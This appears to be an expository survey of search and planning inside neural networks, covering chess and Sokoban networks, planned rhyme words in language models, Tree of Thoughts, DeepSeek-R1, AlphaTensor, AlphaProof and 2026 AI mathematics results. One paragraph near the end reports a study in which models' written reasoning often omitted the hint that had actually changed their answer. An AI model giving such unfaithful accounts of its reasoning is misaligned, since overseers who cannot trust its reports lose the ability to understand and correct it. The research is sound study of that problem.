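In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations partway through a computation and measure the effect on the output. They may set the activations to zero, add a pattern that represents a particular concept, or copy in activations from a different input (activation patching). If changing the representation of a future move alters the present move, the network was using that representation, but showing that it compared several futures takes further evidence.

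### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. To find positions where rules of thumb would probably fail, they started with 900,000 puzzles with one winning move each. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela could not, which left about 22,500. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

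For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's very little. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into Leela's computation for the original. The square where White's second move would land, h4 in the example, had an unusually large influence. Copying its activations in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

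Leela also has a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. This link can be cut by setting one of about 1.5 million similar numbers to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, doing so was equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. A probe could read White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly weighted copy.

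This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but it covers only one line of play per puzzle. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they suggested might be called search. Because they used selected puzzles, their results also don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, with large differences between positions. He also found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, which suggests a tentative yes to the first of the four questions. However, a network can represent several sequences without comparing how good they are.

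The network's final move can also differ from the one its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each layer directly to the stage that picks the move, to see what the network would play if it stopped there. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which some intermediate layer picked the winning move and the full network did not. The look-ahead was working normally there. The same squares mattered, and a probe read White's second move with up to 79% accuracy.

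Most of these solutions involve sacrificing a piece, and the network's late layers shift its choice towards safer moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from caution, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The late layers still improve play overall, since stopping one layer early lowered the network's tournament rating by about 600 points.

Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, also estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move as better than the position after the move it chose. A search one move deep using these estimates would therefore nearly always have ranked the winning move above the one played. The forward pass does not reliably make that comparison. With enough tree search, the full program finds the moves the network missed.

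Leela's network therefore looks ahead, may follow more than one line of play, and sometimes fails to use what it finds. The fourth question doesn't apply in the usual way to a single forward pass.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Better evidence comes from DRC, a 2019 network design that can use extra computing time and plays the puzzle game Sokoban well. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. DRC runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries a memory between moves. It learns by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

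Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network for 250 million moves on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. Their probes predicted, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form mostly connected routes from boxes to targets. In the levels they show, several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Sometimes a longer route replaces a short one that turns out to be blocked.

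To test whether the network uses these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They then added patterns to its activations: the one their probes had learned for "never" on the short route, and one for a direction at the start of the long route.

| Change to the third layer | Player takes the long path | Box takes the long route |
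|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the trained probes | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Random patterns | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The network's plans became more accurate when the player had to stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 more passes through its layers. Copies of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training began to solve more levels when given extra thinking time at about the stage when the probes could read their plans.

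The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, because it came from hand-picked examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described a mechanism by studying the weights of another DRC network, trained on 10 × 10 boards. They found sets of activations, which they called path channels, that each cover the whole board. A high activation on a square means the network is inclined to push a box in a certain direction from there.

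1. The network puts high values on squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Its weights extend each path in the same direction, or round a corner when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can take its place.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

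In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed. Erasing the memory in the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Showing a network of this design the first view of a level ten times before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7%.

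The answer to all four questions is yes here, which makes this the clearest known case of a network that learned to search while being trained on a game. Taufeeque and colleagues also conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. That is harder to establish, because the definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The network marks targets and obstacles, but the researchers found no sign that the path channels measure a route's length, even though every step reduced the network's reward in training. It usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path joins up first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes. Brooks's robot Toto found its way similarly.

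The DRC design also favours search. Its memory is laid out like the board, and it repeats its layers and keeps results between moves, which are the conditions Hubinger and colleagues had singled out. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without this kind of memory, but leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

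### Planned words in language models

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, so it might choose each one without planning ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

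The researchers looked for features, patterns of activation that tend to go with a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing both and adding a feature for "green" made a different ending more likely, but only at the line break. Changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it, so the model was preparing the line for its ending.

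The model therefore represented at least two candidate words, and its plan affected what it wrote. The experiments do not show that it judged which word would make the better line. The rhyme could have activated both words, and the carrot could have favoured "rabbit", without the model comparing the finished lines. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Their tools, which rely on an approximate copy of the model, gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

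Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning without written reasoning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). They tested five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model needs to already represent "accountant".

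The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the largest model's features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening the same features in models that had failed made it more likely, so the choice of article involved backward planning over a distance of one word.

Couplets gave a different result. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line with those for another, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming success rate of about 60%. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme did not make it more likely. With the replacement still active, a model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original words as from those it had written under the change. These models mostly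 retain the rhyme and use it near the end of the line.

Three other papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reproduces, in open models, Anthropic's finding about the line break. *Where's the Plan?* distinguishes future words that a probe can read from places where an intervention changes the ending, and finds that the latter depend on the model and its size. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a broad overview, treats the poem experiment as some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting.

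These studies cover models much smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026. Since planning improved with size in the Qwen-3 family, the studies probably underestimate how much the strongest models plan. Hanna and Ameisen also discuss one reason ordinary training may encourage little planning. When a model trains on text, it receives the correct next word whatever it would have chosen, so it never has to continue from its own bad start. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output does require this, and may encourage more planning.

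None of the language-model experiments varied how much internal computation a trained model does, but developers can build in more. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), researchers trained transformers to compute several internal steps ahead before producing an output. In Sudoku, for example, if one cell allows 1 or 3 and the next empty cell allows only 3, a model that looks one cell ahead can tell that the first must be 1. The extra steps raised accuracy on 9 × 9 puzzles from 15% to 35%, and the researchers interpret them as holding several possible states at once. So a transformer can benefit from internal look-ahead that its usual training does not produce, at least on puzzles where an early mistake ruins the rest of the solution.

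## Search in written reasoning and in AI mathematics, from 2022

A simpler way to give language models extra computation before they answer is to have them write out their reasoning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models solved many more arithmetic word problems when the prompt included a few examples worked step by step, a method they called chain-of-thought prompting. A model runs a full forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, with everything written so far as input, so writing more text gives it more computation. The text also serves as its memory. The Sokoban networks that learned to search had extra computation and memory too.

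In the puzzle Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model might write that 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, and that it will try 10 − 4 = 6 instead. That leaves 6, 9 and 13, and since 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24, it has an answer. The model proposes a step in writing, judges it, drops it and picks another, which fits the first section's definition of explicit search. No separate program manages this process, but a developer can write one that keeps track of the options and calls the model only to suggest and judge steps.

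### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built a program of this kind. For Game of 24 it works breadth-first.

1. The model proposes several possible next calculations.
2. In separate calls, the model judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The program keeps the five most promising sets of numbers, drops the rest and returns to step 1, until only one number is left in each.

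The model generates and evaluates the candidates, and ordinary code searches through them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the code can search breadth-first or depth-first, so a developer can change the search method without changing the model.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 100 hard puzzles with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
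|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one correct answer among 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one set of numbers per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first calculation. GPT-4 still continued them to the end, since it seldom revised what it had written.

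Game of 24 is a tiny search problem, though. There are 36 possible first calculations, then 18, then 6, so an ordinary program can try all 3,888 sequences in a fraction of a second. The experiment shows how much a poor generator gains from a test and a way to backtrack, not that language models are good at searching. The method also improved results in creative writing and small crosswords, where the options are harder to list. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the method uses a lot of computation at run time.

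### Sampling many answers

Sampling is a cruder search. The developer has the model answer the same question many times and keeps the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If GPT-4 had a 4% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would solve about 98% of them within 100 attempts, but it solved 49%. The 4% is an average over puzzles of different difficulty, and on about half of them the model's chance was so close to zero that even 100 attempts didn't help.

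Someone also has to recognize the correct answer among the hundred. In Game of 24, simple arithmetic is enough to check each answer. Where no such test exists, developers either choose the most common answer by vote or train another network to score the answers. Voting helped little in Game of 24 because most of the answers were wrong. In September 2024 OpenAI reported results for both methods with o1, its first model trained to reason at length, on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The model scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scorer chose among 1,000. Each gain of about ten points took at least fifteen times as much computation. Newer models get nearly all such questions right on the first attempt, so training has since replaced most of this sampling, as it replaced look-ahead in Jones's Hex experiments.

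### Stream of Search

Language models usually learn from finished solutions, which leave out the dead ends. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer from scratch on text that included dead ends. They used Countdown, a relative of Game of 24 in which the target number varies. Simple programs searched for solutions in different ways, and the researchers wrote out each search as one string, including every failed branch and return to an earlier point.

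The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports a training set of 500,000 searches, of which only 57% reached a solution. A transformer trained on these searches solved about 51% of new problems, compared with about 26% for one trained only on the best solutions. After further training on its own output, the first transformer solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original programs could solve.

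*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a way for a model to learn from its failed searches. If a search gets the first calculation right but never finds the second, for example, the researchers edit one line so that the search finds it, delete everything after that line, and let the model continue from there. The model then learns the correct step in a context it would actually produce, after its own mistakes.

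A model that searches within a single text can use its earlier failures, whereas in Tree of Thoughts the call that judges one set of numbers has no record of what went wrong with the others. An outer program is more reliable because it never loses its place or tries the same branch twice, and a developer can work out in advance what it will cover. A model searching within its own text may repeat itself or declare a dead end that isn't one, and its abandoned ideas stay in the text and can influence what it writes next.

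### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to repeat AlphaZero's training loop with text and reported in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the attempt failed. The researchers prompted the model to mark the separate steps of its reasoning, used Monte Carlo tree search with a previously trained value model to find answers, and trained on the results.

The researchers gave two reasons for the failure. First, the search space was far larger than in chess. A chess player chooses among about 35 moves, so ten turns allow about 3 × 10¹⁵ sequences. A language model chooses each token from around 100,000, so ten tokens allow about 10⁵⁰. Second, the value model was hard to train, and because it guided every step of the search, its errors affected all the results. Tree search with a trained value model did improve answers at run time, but the researchers could not get the language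 model to keep improving by learning from its own searches.

They also tried a model that scored each reasoning step, but found it hard to define a step. The model ranked finished answers well, but it didn't help enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek's successful method tests whole answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the tests used for R1-Zero, the first version. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code the model has written, and also checks the format. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The adjustment for an answer with reward r is proportional to

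(r − average reward of the group) / (spread of the rewards).

If two answers out of eight are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The score applies to the whole answer, so if a right answer contains a dead end and a recovery, training reinforces both.

This is also sampling with a goal test, but done during training. Developers can supply the test because they choose questions with known answers, but the finished model does not have it. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that R1-Zero began to reflect and explore alternative approaches during training, without the example searches that Gandhi and colleagues gave their model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, and its answers became much longer.

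*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects changed direction, notes that DeepSeek's researchers placed their failed attempts at tree search early in the project but did not say whether the attempts came before R1-Zero. This leaves some doubt about the common account that tree search lost to reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since made tree search work in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports an average of 62.95% on mathematical benchmarks, the best result at the time for models with 1.5 billion parameters, using 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. This doesn't show that DeepSeek could have done the same with a much larger model, but it makes it seem less likely that tree search failed because of the nature of language.

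### Measurements of backtracking

DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "retry" in R1-Zero's answers. These words became several times more common during training, and "wait" went from almost absent to frequent at a late stage. The counts show that the writing changed, but not that the model tried new ideas, since a model can write "wait" and then repeat the same idea.

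Two other experiments from 2025 tested whether such behaviour helps. Gandhi and a different group of colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models on Countdown. A Qwen model, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved a great deal. A Llama model hardly improved unless the researchers first showed it examples of checking and backtracking. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with correct ones, so the model seems to have gained more from the procedure than from the solutions.

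When a model was about to stop reasoning, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait", which made it continue. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 right answers out of 30. One would expect a rise if extra written reasoning works as search does, but this one was only two questions.

More backtracking doesn't always improve a model's answers. Yue Wang and colleagues studied R1 and similar models in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) and found that the models switched between approaches far more often in wrong answers than in right ones. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line of thought that other language models judged correct. The models had found a good approach and dropped it, much as Leela's chess network found winning sacrifices in its middle layers and then played something safer. Better evaluation would have helped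 these models more than additional candidates.

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), Tian Qin and colleagues compared one long text that backtracks with several short independent attempts, using the same amount of computation for each approach. Backtracking did better at Sudoku. It did worse at Countdown, partly because training on fixed records of searches had limited the model to the strategies in those records.

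Models also differ from people in what they try. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance and repeated old combinations less often than ordinary language models did, but it tried more new combinations that failed than people or o1 did.

All of this work assumes that the written reasoning produces the answer, which is only partly true. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and R1 in 39%. A model can thus write a convincing account of weighing options when something else determined its choice. The experiments with "Wait" and with independent attempts avoid this problem because they measure how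 the answers change when the amount or arrangement of the text changes.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Several kinds of system can be compared on one problem, matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, as Pietraho (2022) explains in *Fast matrix multiplication*. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. A large matrix can be divided into four blocks, so the method can be repeated at every scale. Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) describes how fast methods for small matrices carry over to large ones in this way. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications falls from n³ to about n^2.81.

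A simpler version of the trick works for multiplying complex numbers. The product of a + bi and c + di has real part ac − bd and imaginary part ad + bc. Computing these directly takes four multiplications, but three are enough: ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). Subtracting the first two from the third gives ad + bc.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned finding such tricks into a one-player game. A table lists the products still to be accounted for, each move uses one multiplication to cancel some of them, and the player wins when the table is all zeros. In the complex-number example, the table starts with four nonzero entries.

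1. Using (a + b)(c + d) for the imaginary part cancels ad and bc but leaves −ac and −bd in their place. The table still has four entries.
2. Using ac in both parts leaves two entries.
3. Using bd in both parts leaves none.

Look-ahead is useful because a player who always cancelled the most entries at once would not start with a move that makes no visible progress. For 4 × 4 matrices, a move is specified by 48 numbers with five allowed values each, so there are about 10³³ moves. AlphaTensor's network proposes a sample of them, and a tree search like AlphaZero's looks ahead from those. AlphaTensor found a method for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, compared with 49 from using Strassen's method twice, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

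AlphaTensor generates candidates in its tree search and can use the table to test exactly whether it has reached the goal, which no chess program can do. DeepMind published the methods AlphaTensor found, so anyone can check them by algebra. The search left open whether 46 multiplications would be enough, because failing to find a shorter game doesn't prove that none exists.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches over computer programs. Gemini language models read earlier programs along with their scores and write modified versions. Ordinary code runs and scores each new program and stores the good ones for later prompts. For matrix multiplication, the programs themselves searched for methods by gradient descent. One of them found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 for such matrices in 56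 years.

AlphaEvolve generates candidates at two levels, programs and matrix methods, and tests the methods exactly. DeepMind released the resulting methods but not the system or a full record of the programs it discarded, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from the language models' proposals and how much from trying so many of them.

### AlphaProof

Mathematicians usually want a proof that covers every case, which testing examples can't provide. The search therefore has to be over proofs, and it needs a way to check them. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks every step of a proof mechanically.

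DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean. A position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a proof step. Lean rejects an illegal step and otherwise returns the new list. A step can split a statement into several cases, so the search has to find one good step for each statement but prove every case that the step creates, as a chess program has to find one good move of its own but handle every reply. AlphaProof had a clear definition of a step and a way to check each one, both of which DeepSeek's tree search lacked.

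In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. A companion program solved the geometry problem. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of the question and trained itself on them, which took up to three days. In these cases training happened at run time, because the program adjusted its weights to answer one question. DeepMind published the method in 2025 but not the trained network.

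A year later OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard without Lean. In a statement reposted on Simon Willison's blog, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that its model had solved five of the six 2025 problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools, writing its proofs in ordinary language. He credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at run time.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

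On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation per result as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

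Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens. If a full draft of an argument takes 20,000 tokens, the model had room for 50 to 1,000 drafts, or more partial ones. By comparison, Deep Blue examined 36 billion positions for a single move. On these figures, if the model was searching at all, its search was extremely narrow, so most of its strength must come from the quality of what it proposes. Newell and Simon had described grandmasters in much the same way.

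Leech and colleagues also report that counterexamples settled only 78 of the 372 problems, or 21%. A conventional search can find counterexamples because a program can test each candidate directly. Most of the results are general proofs.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, thinks AI often gets its most surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". He credits its patience and its knowledge of a vast range of techniques. According to the same article, the real news is that written reasoning can explore a problem systematically without the elaborate mathematical software that earlier efforts relied on.

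Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether the model had produced its proofs in one go, with Lean checking them afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. If it went back and forth, Lean guided the search, as it does in AlphaProof, and the method might not work in fields without such a checker. An earlier OpenAI release of ten results offers a hint. According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it wrote the Lean versions afterwards. In that case the model had to judge its own ideas while it worked.

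OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results, and at least one major result, about the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, a success rate of about 9%, so it was also sampling over problems.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the papers have Lean code. None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had any. For papers without Lean code, mathematicians have to act as the goal test. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection from the collection, marks which results have a Lean version and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the rest could have issues. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. That was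 easy for the zeta function result, whose statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve searched for better ways to multiply matrices of a fixed size. Theorists had long studied the exponent, the smallest power of n that the number of multiplications can approach as n × n matrices grow. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that decades of work had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, applied repeatedly, gives a weaker bound of 2.79.

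In early October OpenAI's model proved an upper bound of 9/4, or 2.25, on the matrix multiplication exponent for complex numbers. Human researchers soon reproduced the proof. Rafael Pass gave an independent constructive proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every number system in which division works. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, added an algorithm that a reader can follow.

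The proof of 24 November showed the other half, that no method can do better. A program that generates and tests multiplication methods could not have shown this, however long it ran, because the claim covers infinitely many methods. The 111-page paper proves it by contradiction.

1. Suppose that some method beats 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. That method could then be used to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different.
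3. The shrinking could be repeated until the network became smaller than a limit proved in companion papers.
4. No network can be that small, so the method cannot exist.

The theorem also shows that, for any n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 1,000 that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the ordinary method.

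The candidates for this result were arguments that the model generated in its own reasoning. The test is a Lean proof that the exponent equals 9/4, with a short file that states the claim. The file defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. It leaves out division, which the paper allows, but Strassen proved in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. Maier explains the proof's structure in detail but does not record the approaches that the model tried and abandoned before it arrived at networks that compare words.
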